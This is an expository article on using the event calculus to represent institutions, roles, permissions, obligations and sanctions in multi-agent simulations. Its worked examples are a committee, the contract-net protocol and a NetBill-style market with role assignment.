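# The event calculus for representing institutions, roles and norms in multi-agent simulations

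## What the event calculus is and how it can describe a role

The event calculus is a logical formalism for working out what is true at each moment from a record of events and a set of rules about their effects. Kowalski and Sergot, two computer scientists at Imperial College London, proposed it in *A Logic-based Calculus of Events* (1986) for updating databases and understanding simple narratives. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the study of programs ("agents") acting among other agents, later used it to describe institutions such as markets, auctions and committees.

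A simulation of an institution must track at every step who holds which role, what that role demands, and whether anyone has broken a rule. In the flood-plain simulation in *Solving social dilemmas by reasoning about expectations* (Sengupta, Cranefield and Pitt, 2021), for instance, a citizen is either a plain-dweller or a plateau-dweller, and the role determines which actions are open to that citizen. With the event calculus, new information only adds events to a record, and the program derives the state at any time, past or present, from that record and a set of rules. If the program instead stored the role in a variable and overwrote it at each change, it would lose the old value and could not check whether someone had the right to act three rounds ago.

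The opening example of the 1986 paper is about who holds which post. Mary is hired as a lecturer on 10 May 1970; John leaves as lecturer on 1 June 1975; Mary leaves as professor on 1 October 1980; Mary is promoted from lecturer to professor on 1 June 1975. The promotion is recorded last, although it happened five years before she left. Kowalski and Sergot add general rules: hiring starts a period of holding a rank, leaving ends one, and promotion ends one and starts another. A program can use these rules to conclude that Mary was a lecturer on 11 May 1970 and a professor on 16 February 1978, though nobody entered either fact.

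### Events, fluents and inertia

An *event* is something that happens at a point in time, such as an agent joining a committee. A *fluent* is a fact that can change over time, such as who chairs the committee. The *narrative* is the time-stamped record of events that the program receives as input. In *The Event Calculus Explained*, Shanahan sums up the method as inferring "what's true when" from "what happens when" and "what actions do".

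The event calculus also needs *inertia*, the default that a fluent keeps its value until an event changes it. Shanahan illustrates the need with a standard puzzle in which someone loads a gun, sneezes, and shoots. The rules state that loading makes the gun loaded and that shooting a loaded gun kills, but the death does not follow, because the rules don't exclude the possibility that sneezing unloads the gun. Listing every non-effect of every event would be hopeless. The difficulty of avoiding such a list is known as the frame problem, and inertia is how the event calculus deals with it. Kowalski and Sergot were concerned with efficiency. The older situation calculus represents the world as a sequence of global snapshots and has to carry every unaffected fact from one snapshot to the next, which they called "so computationally inefficient as to be intolerable". In their calculus each fact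 has its own period, and an event affects only the periods that it starts or ends.

Five predicates are enough for the basic version. Authors spell them differently, but the meanings are stable.

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| initially(F) | fluent F holds at time 0 |
| happensAt(E, T) | event E happens at time T |
| initiates(E, F, T) | if E happens at T, F starts to hold |
| terminates(E, F, T) | if E happens at T, F stops holding |
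| holdsAt(F, T) | F holds at time T |

The designer of an institution writes the *initiates* and *terminates* rules. The narrative supplies *initially* and *happensAt*. The program computes *holdsAt*, using axioms that are the same for every application. In the form that Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, give them, with small changes of notation, they are:

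```
holdsAt(F, T)   ← initially(F) ∧ not broken(F, 0, T)

holdsAt(F, T)   ← happensAt(E, S) ∧ S < T ∧ initiates(E, F, S)
                  ∧ not broken(F, S, T)

broken(F, S, T) ← happensAt(E, U) ∧ S ≤ U ∧ U < T
                  ∧ terminates(E, F, U)
```

The arrow reads "if". A fluent holds at time T if it held at the start or an earlier event initiated it, and no event between then and T has terminated it. This is the persistence axiom, which builds inertia into the logic.

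In these rules, *not* means negation as failure, so the program treats "not p" as true when it cannot prove p. The program therefore treats its record as complete, and adding a new event can make it withdraw a conclusion that depended on *not*.

In Kowalski and Sergot's example, someone later discovers that Mary left in January 1978 and came back in October 1979. The program would then drop its conclusion that she was a professor in February 1978, without anyone having to delete it.

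Because the inequalities require S to come strictly before T, a fluent does not hold at the moment of the event that initiates it, but still holds at the moment of the event that terminates it. A chair appointed at time 2 is chair from time 3, and an outgoing chair is still chair at the moment of replacement.

### Time in whole steps

Simulations mostly advance in rounds and use the *discrete event calculus*, in which time points are integers. Mueller introduced its axioms in *Event Calculus Reasoning Through Satisfiability* (2004) so that event-calculus problems could be given to SAT solvers, fast general-purpose programs that look for an assignment of true and false satisfying a large formula. The standard axioms involve three time points at once, so the formula grows with the cube of the number of time points. With integers, Mueller could rewrite all but the two axioms for gradual change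 so that each has a single time variable, and he proved the two versions logically equivalent when time is restricted to integers. A simulation of 100 rounds then needs on the order of a hundred instances of such an axiom for each fluent, rather than a million.

The event calculus also needs a rule for getting from one time step to the next. *Formal Specification of Artificial Institutions Using the Event Calculus* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) states that a fluent that holds at t still holds at t + 1 unless an event at t terminates it, and that a fluent that does not hold at t still does not hold at t + 1 unless an event at t initiates it. An initiating or terminating event at t determines the fluent's value at t + 1. The designer can also release a fluent from this inertia, so that its value can change without a new event. Mueller's example is the height of a falling leaf, which changes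 at every step.

### Institutions, roles and norms in plain words

An *institution* is a set of roles and rules that give agents' actions conventional effects and allow those actions to be judged. Artikis and Pitt, in *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, take their definition from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who describes institutions as working rules that determine, among other things, who is eligible to make decisions in a given area and which actions are allowed or constrained. De Vos (2025), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguishes an institution from an organisation, which is a concrete group of individuals that instantiates the institution. For example, a committee's standing orders are an institution, while its members form an organisation.

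A *role* is a position in an institution that fixes which actions, powers and duties its holder has. The role remains when its holder changes, so people can write rules for "the chair" before anyone knows who the chair will be. A *norm* is a rule about how holders of a role, or members of a group, ought to behave. A *permission* is a norm that allows an action, a *prohibition* forbids one, and an *obligation* requires one, often by a deadline. In a survey of models of artificial institutions, Fornara and Balke-Visser (2018) list the usual parts of a formal norm: its type (permission, prohibition or obligation), the agent or role it addresses, the conditions that activate and deactivate it, the action or state of affairs it covers, and the sanctions or rewards attached to it.

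Agents can still perform an act that is prohibited in this sense. Artikis and Sergot stress that in such systems what is the case may differ from what ought to be the case, since agents whose designers have competing interests can break a rule by accident or on purpose. The formalism therefore has to represent forbidden acts that took place, and it can, because *happensAt* and the fluents for permission are independent of each other.

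### A committee in five rules

Take a committee whose members can join, leave, and be made chair. Five rules cover the changes of role:

```
initiates(join(A), member(A), T)
initiates(appoint(A), chair(A), T)  ← holdsAt(member(A), T)
terminates(appoint(A), chair(B), T) ← holdsAt(member(A), T) ∧ A ≠ B
terminates(leave(A), member(A), T)
terminates(leave(A), chair(A), T)
```

Joining makes an agent a member. Appointing a member makes that member chair and ends the term of any other chair. Leaving ends membership and, if the leaver was chair, the chairmanship. Both appointment rules require the appointee to be a member. If only the *initiates* rule had this condition, appointing an outsider would remove the current chair without installing a new one. The rules do not specify who is entitled to make an appointment. That depends on institutional power, the capacity to create a conventional fact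 by performing a specified act.

Two more lines attach a norm to the role and define what it is to break it:

```
holdsAt(permitted(A, open_meeting), T) ← holdsAt(chair(A), T)

breach(A, T) ← happensAt(open_meeting(A), T)
               ∧ not holdsAt(permitted(A, open_meeting), T)
```

Only the chair may open a meeting. This permission needs no separate *initiates* rule, because an agent has it only while holding the role, and for as long as it does. The designer has chosen here to treat any action without a permission as forbidden; another committee might allow whatever its rules do not expressly forbid. A duty, such as signing the minutes, would take the same form, with *obliged* in place of *permitted*.

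Suppose Ruth is a member from the start, and six events follow: Omar joins at time 1, Ruth becomes chair at 2, Ruth opens a meeting at 4, Omar becomes chair at 5, Ruth opens another meeting at 7, and Omar leaves at 8.

| Time | Event at that time | Fluents that hold | Who may open a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | member(ruth) | nobody |
| 1 | join(omar) | member(ruth) | nobody |
| 2 | appoint(ruth) | member(ruth), member(omar) | nobody |
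| 3 | | member(ruth), member(omar), chair(ruth) | Ruth |
| 4 | open_meeting(ruth) | member(ruth), member(omar), chair(ruth) | Ruth |
| 5 | appoint(omar) | member(ruth), member(omar), chair(ruth) | Ruth |
| 6 | | member(ruth), member(omar), chair(omar) | Omar |
| 7 | open_meeting(ruth) | member(ruth), member(omar), chair(omar) | Omar |
| 8 | leave(omar) | member(ruth), member(omar), chair(omar) | Omar |
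| 9 | | member(ruth) | nobody |

The entry for time 7 illustrates the axioms. To find out whether chair(ruth) holds then, the program looks for an earlier event that initiated it and finds Ruth's appointment at time 2, which was valid because she was a member. It then searches from time 2 up to, but not including, time 7 for an event that terminated the fluent. It finds Omar's appointment at time 5, which was valid because Omar had joined at time 1 and not yet left. That appointment breaks chair(ruth), and no other event could have initiated it, so the proof fails and Ruth has no permission to open a meeting. The meeting at time 7 is therefore a breach, although the one at time 4 was in order.

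### What happens without the rule for the old chair

If the designer deletes the line that makes an appointment end the previous chair's term, nothing terminates chair(ruth), so inertia keeps it true from time 3 onward. The committee then has two chairs from time 6 to time 8, and Ruth's meeting at time 7 becomes permitted, so the breach disappears. At time 9, after Omar has gone, the state looks normal because the committee has one chair again, but that chair is Ruth, whose term should have ended at time 5.

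No error message appears when the committee has two chairs, because no rule limits it to one. Someone who inspected only the final state would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

Kowalski and Sergot encountered a similar fault in the record itself. In their example, Jack is recorded as becoming a professor twice and leaving once, after the second appointment. Some unreported event must have ended the first professorship, but their early rules could end a period only at a reported event, so they would have extended the first professorship to the final departure. Kowalski and Sergot therefore added rules that infer an unrecorded end, and a predicate, *Incompatible*, for facts that cannot hold at once. One of their examples is that two people cannot possess the same object at the same time, and a chairmanship is much like such an object.

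Later versions offer other protections. Artikis and Sergot let a fluent take values, so the designer writes chair = ruth where the committee above has chair(ruth). Under one general axiom, an event that gives a fluent a new value terminates any other value it had, so the forgotten rule is no longer needed. The chair can also be vacant, because their version does not require a fluent to have a value at every time. These benefits depend on the designer choosing the right fluent. In their voting example, Artikis and Pitt record roles as separate true-or-false facts, one for each pair of agent and role, so the end of a term still needs its own rule.

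In Mueller's version, the designer can add a constraint that no two agents are chair at the same time. If the *terminates* rule is missing, inertia keeps Ruth as chair and the appointment makes Omar chair too. This violates the constraint, so the solver finds no consistent history. Automatic repair would be more convenient, but a simulation that stops is easier to debug than one that continues without reporting violations. De Vos also describes constraints on which roles one agent may combine. A trader who deals may never handle settlement, while a buyer may become a seller but not be both at once.

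The condition A ≠ B in the committee's third rule matters because without it, Ruth's first appointment would both initiate and terminate chair(ruth) at the same instant. Under the axioms of Artikis and Sergot, she would never become chair, because a termination at the initiating moment counts as a break. She would become chair under Shanahan's simple axioms, where a break must come strictly later. Under Mueller's axioms, the two effects contradict each other. A rule copied unchanged from one version of the calculus to another can therefore change its meaning.

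### Predicting, checking and comparing

The same committee rules can serve quite different purposes.

*Predicting a state*, or temporal projection, means working out what will hold after a list of events, given the initial situation. Fornara and Colombetti use it to follow the evolution of a simulated institution. They use the Discrete Event Calculus Reasoner, an open-source program that works by conversion to satisfiability problems, according to its page, *Commonsense Reasoning with the Discrete Event Calculus Reasoner*. Designers can also use temporal projection to find gaps in the rules before any agent encounters them. The last row of the committee table shows one such gap. Once Omar has left, nobody may open a meeting, and the rules provide no successor.

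*Checking past conduct* means comparing each event that has already occurred with the permissions in force at the time. It helps that events can be added to the record in any order. Suppose the secretary files Omar's appointment late, at time 10. Until then the program reports nothing wrong with Ruth's second meeting; afterwards it reports a breach at time 7. The revised answer is correct about who was chair, but it doesn't account for whether Ruth knew. A designer who wants ignorance to count as an excuse has to add fluents for what each agent had learned.

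*Comparing possible actions* takes place before any of them has happened. At time 7, Ruth could extend the narrative in two ways, one in which she opens the meeting and one in which Omar does, and run the projection on both. Only one extension contains a breach. Fornara and Balke-Visser mention that agents can use such what-if reasoning to decide whether to comply with a norm, given its rewards and sanctions. In planning, by contrast, the program receives a goal and searches for events that would bring it about, whereas an agent comparing actions already has its options and wants to know their consequences.

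Artikis and Sergot take what they call a bird's-eye view, judging the system as an outside observer. That is enough for prediction and checking, but an agent that compares its options needs access to the rules and the current state while the simulation is running. It also has to guess what the other agents will do. The rules establish that Omar may open the meeting at time 7, but not that he will. If he stays at home, Ruth's lawful option leaves the committee without a meeting.

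## Powers, permissions, obligations and sanctions, 1999 to 2009

The rules for Ruth and Omar's committee carry no dates, so they apply at every time point. If at time 6 the members adopt the rule about opening meetings, a program will still use it to judge a meeting opened at time 1. Legal rules can't work like that. *Formalizing Legislation in the Event Calculus* (Di Bello, 2007) gives the example of a law on social benefits that comes into force on 1 January 2007, covers people who met its requirements between 1975 and 1980, and pays nothing before 2020. This law involves three different periods, whereas an event-calculus rule has no time limit. Di Bello credits this observation to *Time and norms* (Hernandez Marin and Sartor, 1999), which extended the calculus to deal with it.

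Hernandez Marin and Sartor separate a norm's applicability, its effect and its validity, according to Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*. Applicability is the time at which the norm's condition must be true for the norm to have its effect. The effect is the duty to do something or refrain from it. A norm is valid while it belongs to the body of rules in force, and Hernandez Marin and Sartor call that period its external time. Its internal time is the period in which the person addressed has to act. If a club's by-law requires members to pay their dues in January and is in force throughout 2025, its external time is the whole year and its internal time is January. The distinction matters for checking past conduct, since nobody can violate the by-law before the club adopts it or after the club drops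 it.

Di Bello's own solution, which differs from theirs, uses ordinary fluents. Enacting an article makes it active, repealing it ends that, and inertia keeps it active in between. Each legal conclusion carries a tag for the article behind it, and counts only if that article is active:

```
initiates(enact(Art), active(Art), T)
terminates(repeal(Art), active(Art), T)

holdsAt(citizen(X), T) ← holdsAt(citizen(X, Art), T)
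                         ∧ holdsAt(active(Art), T)
```

The effect of a repeal depends on the version of the calculus. Suppose a child found abandoned in Italy becomes a citizen under article 1, and parliament later repeals the article. In Di Bello's version, every fluent that holds persists until an event ends it, so the child remains a citizen. Under Artikis and Sergot's axioms, only fluents that an event initiated or that held at the start persist, so the child would lose citizenship on the day of the repeal. Conclusions can also depend on one another. If article 1 grants citizenship after an approval that article 2 defines, the program has to check that both articles are active.

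In *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus* (2014), Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn raised a separate timing problem with duties that bind at once. For example, an Australian telecommunications code requires suppliers to acknowledge a telephone complaint immediately. Under the usual axioms, the duty would begin one step after the complaint, too late to comply. Hashmi and colleagues therefore added a special triggering event with a delay, which may be zero, before the duty starts. They did not cover norms that take effect retroactively.

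### Judging agents from outside

In *Animated Specifications of Computational Societies* (2002), Artikis, Pitt and Sergot asked what an agent's act brings about, whether the agent was allowed to perform it, and what follows if it was not. They had in mind electronic markets and negotiations where rival parties supply the agents. They developed their answer in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* (Artikis, Sergot and Pitt), a 2006 technical report that became a journal article in 2009. In the report they assumed that the rules stay the same while the agents interact, so it does not cover how rules are enacted or repealed.

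The agents in such a society have private programs, conflicting goals and unpredictable behaviour, so Artikis and colleagues write rules only about what an observer can establish from outside. An auction house can have a rule against bidding after the deadline, because bids are timestamped, but a rule against bidding in bad faith would be unenforceable if the only evidence were the bidder's beliefs. The limitation of this approach is that the rules determine an agent's situation but not how the agent will reason about it. The 2002 paper supposes that agents usually know their own powers, because they need them to make plans, but do not necessarily know what they are permitted to do.

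The framework has four levels. In an auction, physical capability determines whether a bidder can send a message, and institutional power determines whether that message counts as a bid. Permissions, prohibitions and obligations determine whether the bidder is allowed or required to send it. The fourth level covers sanctions and other means of enforcement. The levels vary independently. For example, a bidder with the power and permission to bid may be unable to do so because the network connection is down.

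### Acts that count as other acts

The level of institutional power is based on an analysis that the philosopher Andrew Jones published with Sergot in 1996. Within an institution, conventions make one act *count as* another. Raising a hand counts as making a bid, and banging a table with a mallet counts as closing a meeting. If a visitor bangs the same table with the mallet, the meeting goes on, because the visitor doesn't have the power to close it that way.

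The philosopher John Searle's distinction between brute and institutional facts underlies this work. Anyone can observe the brute fact that a person is holding a painting. The person's ownership of it is an institutional fact, which requires an act by someone with the right power, such as an auctioneer declaring the painting sold. The new owner then gains the power to transfer the painting to someone else.

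Artikis and colleagues call an act *valid* if the agent had the power to perform it at that moment. In the notation used for the committee, with *pow* for institutional power, their definition is:

```
holdsAt(valid(A, Act), T) ↔ holdsAt(pow(A, Act), T)
                            ∧ happensAt(Act, T)
```

Permission is separate from power. An auction house may forbid people to bid if they cannot pay, while still giving every registered bidder the power to bid. If a registered bidder who cannot pay makes a bid, it breaks a rule but is still valid, so it raises the price and the auctioneer must take it into account. The rules may also permit bidding at any time but give bidders the power to bid only until a deadline. A late bid is then permitted but invalid, so it has no effect on the auction.

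A model that represented only power or only permission would get such cases wrong. If it treated forbidden bids as void, the penniless bidder could never win, so the problem of unpaid bills would not arise. If it treated every bid that has an effect as permitted, the auction house would have no grounds to complain about that bidder's bid. According to the 2006 report, most work on open agent societies did not represent institutional power explicitly.

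### The contract net as a set of rules

Artikis and colleagues apply the framework to the contract-net protocol, a procedure from around 1980 for allocating tasks by inviting bids. In their scenario, *explorer* agents map the distribution of oil and sell the results, and a *cartographer* buys them. The cartographer calls for proposals for a task, such as mapping a region, and explorers may bid until a deadline. The cartographer then awards the task to one bidder and rejects the rest, rejects every bidder, or starts another round with a new call. The winner has to report its result by a deadline, after which the cartographer has to pay.

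Any agent is physically able to send any of these messages at any time. An explorer can broadcast a call for proposals, for example, but this achieves nothing if the explorer lacks the power to issue one. Deadlines are also events, produced by a global clock.

These are the rules from Artikis and colleagues for the power to bid, with the variables and deadlines renamed for readability. C stands for a cartographer, E for an explorer and R for the round:

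```
initiates(cfp(C, E, Task, R), pow(E, bid(E, C, Offer, R)) = true, T)
    ← holdsAt(pow(C, cfp(C, E, Task, R)) = true, T)
      ∧ matches(Task, Offer)

initiates(bid(E, C, Offer, R), pow(E, bid(E, C, Offer, R)) = false, T)
    ← holdsAt(pow(E, bid(E, C, Offer, R)) = true, T)

initiates(bidding_closes, pow(E, bid(E, C, Offer, R)) = false, T)
    ← holdsAt(pow(E, bid(E, C, Offer, R)) = true, T)
```

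A call for proposals gives explorers the power to bid, provided the cartographer had the power to issue the call. An explorer may offer a related task instead of the one in the call, such as a map of Wales when the call was for the whole United Kingdom. *Matches* defines which tasks are related. An explorer loses the power to bid after making a valid bid or when the deadline passes. Throughout the protocol, each valid act likewise creates the powers needed for the next step.

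As written, the second rule is too narrow for its purpose because it removes only the power to repeat the same offer. An explorer that had bid for Wales could still bid for Scotland. In the published run, however, an explorer loses its power to bid after one bid. A parallel version of the protocol, in the action language C+, includes the missing condition that an explorer has the power to bid only if it has made no valid bid in that round.

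Permission is simple in this example, because an agent has permission to do exactly what it has the power to do:

```
holdsAt(per(A, Act) = true, T)  ← holdsAt(pow(A, Act) = true, T)
holdsAt(per(A, Act) = false, T) ← not holdsAt(per(A, Act) = true, T)
```

That choice was made for convenience. Artikis and colleagues point out that the cartographer could equally have the power to issue more than one call but be forbidden to do so.

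Obligations arise at three points. The cartographer has to reject the remaining bids once it has awarded the task, the winner has to report, and the cartographer has to pay for the report. Each resembles a commitment, in that one agent owes something to another. The rules for reporting are:

```
initiates(awarding_closes, obl(E, inform(E, C, Result, R)) = true, T)
    ← holdsAt(validActionHappened(award(C, E, Task, R)) = true, T)
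      ∧ result_of(Task, Result)

initiates(report_due, obl(E, inform(E, C, Result, R)) = false, T)
    ← holdsAt(obl(E, inform(E, C, Result, R)) = true, T)

initiates(report_due, sanctioned(E) = true, T)
    ← holdsAt(obl(E, inform(E, C, Result, R)) = true, T)
```

The obligation begins when the period for making awards closes. If it still holds when the report is due, the deadline both ends it and triggers a sanction. Both effects are possible because the obligation, like an outgoing chair's term, still holds at the time of the event that ends it. If termination took effect immediately, the obligation would already have ended when the last rule was applied, and no explorer would ever incur a sanction.

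### A late bid and a missing report

The published run has one cartographer, c1, and three explorers, e1, e2 and e3. The right-hand column lists the main powers, obligations and sanctions in force at each time, before that time's event takes effect.

| Time | Event | Situation at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | c1 can call for proposals |
| 1 | c1 calls for proposals for map x | c1 can call for proposals |
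| 2 | e2 bids, offering map w | all three explorers can bid |
| 3 | bidding closes | e1 and e3 can bid |
| 4 | e1 bids, offering map x | c1 can award or reject e2's bid, or issue a new call |
| 5 | c1 issues a new call, for map y | as at time 4 |
| 6 | e2 bids, offering map z | all three explorers can bid |
| 7 | bidding closes | e1 and e3 can bid |
| 8 | c1 awards the task to e2 | c1 can award or reject e2's bid |
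| 9 | awarding closes | |
| 10 | report falls due | e2 can report, and must |
| 11 | | e2 is under sanction |

Explorer e1 bids at time 4. The call at time 1 gave it the power to bid, but the bidding deadline at time 3 ended that power, so the bid is invalid and changes no one's powers. The bid is also forbidden, because permission to bid here depends on having the power to bid. However, e1 incurs no sanction, because the rules sanction only unmet obligations.

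At time 8 the cartographer can no longer issue a new call, because this version of the protocol allows only two rounds. The cartographer awards the task to e2, which never reports. e2's obligation to report, which began after time 9, is still in force when the report falls due at time 10, and e2 is under sanction from time 11.

If time advances in whole steps, e2 could not have avoided the sanction. Its power to report begins at time 10, and a report at time 10 would end the obligation only from time 11. The obligation would still hold at the deadline, time 10, so e2 would be sanctioned even though it had reported. With real-valued time, which the calculus also allows, e2 could have reported between 9 and 10. A simulation that runs in rounds needs at least one free step between the start of an obligation and its deadline, or agents will appear to break rules they had no opportunity to keep.

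In the 2006 report, the sanction is only a mark on e2's record and has no further consequence. In the 2002 version, an explorer that fails to report loses the power to enter another contract net, and a cartographer that fails to pay loses the power to start one. The mark also doesn't include the reason for it. Akinkunmi and Babalola make the same criticism of later event-calculus work by Artikis and Sergot. A rule that only links a condition to an obligation has no name, so the program cannot report which norm an agent violated, and the agent would need to know this to correct its behaviour. Akinkunmi and Babalola therefore give each norm an identifier, which every obligation derived from it carries.

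Artikis and colleagues produced the run with the *Society Visualiser*, a program that keeps the rules in the logic-programming language Prolog and displays each agent's powers, permissions, obligations, sanctions and valid actions at any chosen time. As they described it in 2002, agents send the Visualiser a copy of every message they send each other, and it adds the message to the narrative and recomputes the state. Agents can also query the program. A designer can simulate a different society by replacing only the rules. The team tested the program on runs with invalid acts and unmet obligations, assuming that no message gets lost. The copies are a weak point if agents have reason to cheat, because an agent could act without sending one. A missing copy of a bid would hardly matter, but a cartographer whose report of payment never arrived would look like a defaulter, and an explorer that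 received a genuine award might deny it.

### Preventing violations or punishing them

An institution can also try to make violations impossible, a strategy that Jones and Sergot named *regimentation*. Artikis and colleagues describe two ways of doing this in an automated auction. The auction house can remove the capability to make forbidden bids by physically blocking the messages, or it can remove the power to make them by changing the definition of a valid bid so that forbidden ones have no effect.

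Sanctioning leaves the agent free to break the rule but attaches a penalty to doing so. The penalty may be a loss of power, such as exclusion from future auctions, or something less formal, such as a bad reputation. Artikis and colleagues think societies need sanctions because there are usually very few opportunities for effective regimentation.

The contract net shows the limits of regimentation. Its designers made permission coincide with power, which regiments every forbidden act, since an act that an agent is not permitted to perform has no effect if it tries. e1's late bid could therefore go unpunished without harming anyone. Omissions are harder to regiment, because the rules can void a bid but cannot produce a map that the explorer has not drawn. The 2002 paper mentions the option of treating obligations as conditions of validity instead, so that a failure to report or pay would invalidate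 the whole protocol. An explorer could then cancel its own award by doing nothing, which seems a poor deterrent.

If the designer of a simulation blocks every violation, the simulation can measure what the rules achieve under full compliance, but not how often agents would break them or whether a penalty would change their behavior.

### What C+ could do, and at what cost

Artikis and colleagues specified the contract net in both the event calculus and C+, a language for describing actions and their effects. A C+ description defines a transition system, a graph of all possible states in which each arrow is an event leading from one state to another. They ran the C+ version with the Causal Calculator, a University of Texas program that translates the description into a formula and passes it to a satisfiability solver.

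The Society Visualiser does only temporal projection. The Causal Calculator does this too, but can also search for events that lead to a state of a given description and reason backwards from a later state to an earlier one. A designer can use these searches to test the rules themselves instead of a single run.

The test case had one cartographer, three explorers, one task and at most two rounds. To know how far to search, Artikis and colleagues worked out the length of the longest possible run. With n explorers and r rounds, and one event at a time, a round takes at most n calls, n bids and one deadline. The closing phase adds an award, n − 1 rejections and five more events: the close of awarding, the report and its deadline, and the payment and its deadline. The longest run therefore has

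```
(2n + 1)r + n + 5
```

events, which comes to 22 for three explorers and two rounds. They then asked for a run of up to 22 events that ends with some agent having the power to do something without permission to do it. The Causal Calculator found none, and as no run is longer, that settles the matter for this society. Another search, for an explorer with an obligation to report on a task that it had not won, also came back empty.

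Neither answer was surprising, since the rules define permission so that it accompanies power, and both results can be proved by hand in a few lines. The method would be more useful for questions that nobody can answer by reading the rules. Artikis and colleagues suggest checking whether a missed report always leads to a sanction, and whether an agent is ever both forbidden and obliged to do the same thing. One could also search for a run in which an explorer reports at the first opportunity and is still sanctioned.

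One backward query was used to find the situation before a single event, given that c1 had permission to call for a proposal from e3 before the event and the power to award the task to e1 after it. In every solution, e1 had already made a valid bid and the event was the close of bidding. Before the event, e2 still had the power to bid in some solutions but not in others. An agent that crashed and recovered could use such queries to reconstruct what it had missed.

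These abilities make the Causal Calculator slower. It has to compile the whole description before answering any query, and repeat part of that work whenever an agent joins or leaves or a new task appears. It also constructs every state in full, even if the user only wants to know whether one agent can bid now. Artikis and colleagues concluded that it was not practical for use while a society is running. The event-calculus program was fast enough, and it scaled better as they added participants or rounds. They did not systematically establish how well the planning searches scale to large numbers of agents, so the proofs cover only very small societies.

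The event-calculus program could also use ordinary Prolog rules for matters unrelated to time, such as which tasks are related, while in C+ everything had to be written as a law of the language. In a transition system the possible next events depend only on the present state, so the C+ version had to store past bids and deadlines as part of that state. The C+ version also left out invalid acts, so the late bid by e1, which the Society Visualiser could accept and disregard, cannot occur in it.

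The comparison is between two programs more than between two logics. Mueller's use of satisfiability solvers allows the event calculus to be used for planning too, with a similar amount of computation. Conversely, Craven and Sergot had translated part of C+ into rules like those of the event calculus to answer prediction queries quickly.

Speed is also the reason no agent changes its role in the C+ version. Artikis and colleagues assumed that a separate procedure had already assigned the agents' roles, and declared the roles "rigid", which in C+ means that no event can change them. C+ could have represented changing roles, but that would have required further laws about who may change to which role and when, and each extra law would have slowed the Causal Calculator.

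The event-calculus rules do not handle a change of role either. In the 2002 version, an agent's role determines whether it has the power to issue the first call, and each later power comes from an earlier act. If c1 gave up the role of cartographer after the bidding had closed, no rule would transfer its powers. Inertia would leave c1, rather than its successor, with the power to award the contract.

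## Assigning roles and changing the rules while agents interact, 2008 to 2012

A single contract net is short enough to run with a fixed set of agents. But in a market that stays open for months, merchants close down and new customers turn up, and someone has to decide whether to admit them. The rules may also stop suiting the market.

Between 2008 and 2012, Artikis, Sergot, Pitt and their colleagues wrote rules for changing who holds a role, and then rules for changing the rules. To show why rules may need to change, Artikis and Pitt list situations that the designers may not have planned for: many sensors in a network fail, voters learn to manipulate a voting procedure, or an organisation turns out to work inefficiently. Artikis and Sergot also give good reasons for settling the rules in advance: designers have more time and computing power than agents do in the middle of a deal, and an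 agent can read the rules before deciding to join.

### Joining and leaving a market

Artikis and Sergot's example is a variant of NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods online. A merchant quotes a price, and a consumer who accepts the quote makes a contract. The merchant then sends the goods, and the consumer a payment order, to a trusted server that completes the exchange. A fluent, *role_of*, records the set of roles that each agent holds. The power to quote a price depends on it:

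```
holdsAt(pow(M, present_quote(M, C, Goods, Price)) = true, T)
    ← holdsAt(role_of(M) = MRoles, T) ∧ merchant ∈ MRoles
      ∧ holdsAt(role_of(C) = CRoles, T) ∧ consumer ∈ CRoles
```

The program recomputes this power from the roles that the agents hold at time T, whereas the powers in the contract net persist by inertia. A merchant who gives up the role can no longer issue quotes, and consumers lose the power to accept that merchant's earlier quotes, even unexpired ones.

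A separate protocol governs the roles. An agent applies to a role-assigning authority, which may then assign the role. These are the rules for consumers, with some variables renamed and some conditions reordered:

```
holdsAt(role_cond(consumer, C) = true, T)
    ← holdsAt(bank_account(C) = (Balance, Available), T)
      ∧ Balance ≥ 1000

holdsAt(pow(C, apply(C, Auth, consumer)) = true, T)
    ← holdsAt(role_of(C) = CRoles, T) ∧ consumer ∉ CRoles
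      ∧ holdsAt(role_of(Auth) = ARoles, T) ∧ authority ∈ ARoles
      ∧ holdsAt(role_cond(consumer, C) = true, T)
      ∧ holdsAt(applied(consumer, C) = false, T)
      ∧ holdsAt(banned(C) = false, T)

holdsAt(pow(Auth, assign(Auth, C, consumer)) = true, T)
    ← holdsAt(role_of(Auth) = ARoles, T) ∧ authority ∈ ARoles
      ∧ holdsAt(applied(consumer, C) = true, T)
      ∧ holdsAt(merchants = M, T) ∧ holdsAt(consumers = N, T)
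      ∧ M ≥ (N + 1)/2

initiates(assign(Auth, C, consumer), role_of(C) = {consumer} ∪ CRoles, T)
    ← holdsAt(pow(Auth, assign(Auth, C, consumer)) = true, T)
      ∧ holdsAt(role_of(C) = CRoles, T)
```

An applicant must have a balance of at least 1,000, must not already be a consumer or have an application pending, and must not be banned. The inequality in the third rule limits the number of consumers, including the new one, to twice the number of merchants. The authority has the power to admit a qualified applicant but no duty to do so. Artikis and Sergot suggest that the authority could decide by an official's choice, a vote, a debate or a lottery.

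The last rule replaces the agent's whole set of roles with a larger set. If the authority makes the same agent a consumer and a merchant at the same time point, each assignment initiates a different set. A fluent can have only one value, so each assignment terminates the other's result, and the agent ends up with no recorded roles.

An agent can resign from a role, or the institution can suspend the agent or take the role away. A merchant has the power to resign only if it has no unexpired quotes and no obligation to deliver goods. Suspension removes some or all of the role's powers for a time. A consumer that misses a payment deadline is suspended for ten time points, but loses the role if it had accepted a quote it could not afford. An agent that has lost all its roles may apply again unless it is also banned.

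The published run begins with ag1 as a merchant, ag2 as a consumer, and ag3 as both.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | ag1 offers ag3 a book for 23 | ag3 can accept the quote |
| 20 | ag4 applies to be a consumer | the application is valid |
| 21 | ag5 applies to be a consumer | the application is valid |
| 22 | ag3 accepts the quote | ag3 owes 23 |
| 23 | the authority makes ag4 a consumer | ag4 is a consumer from time 24 |
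| 24 | ag1 sends the book to the server | |
| 25 | ag3 tries to resign as consumer | no effect, because ag3 owes money |
| 28 | ag3 sends a payment order for 13 | ag3 still owes 23 |
| 32 | the payment deadline passes | ag3 is only a merchant from time 33 |
| 33 | ag1 resigns as merchant | ag1 has left the market |

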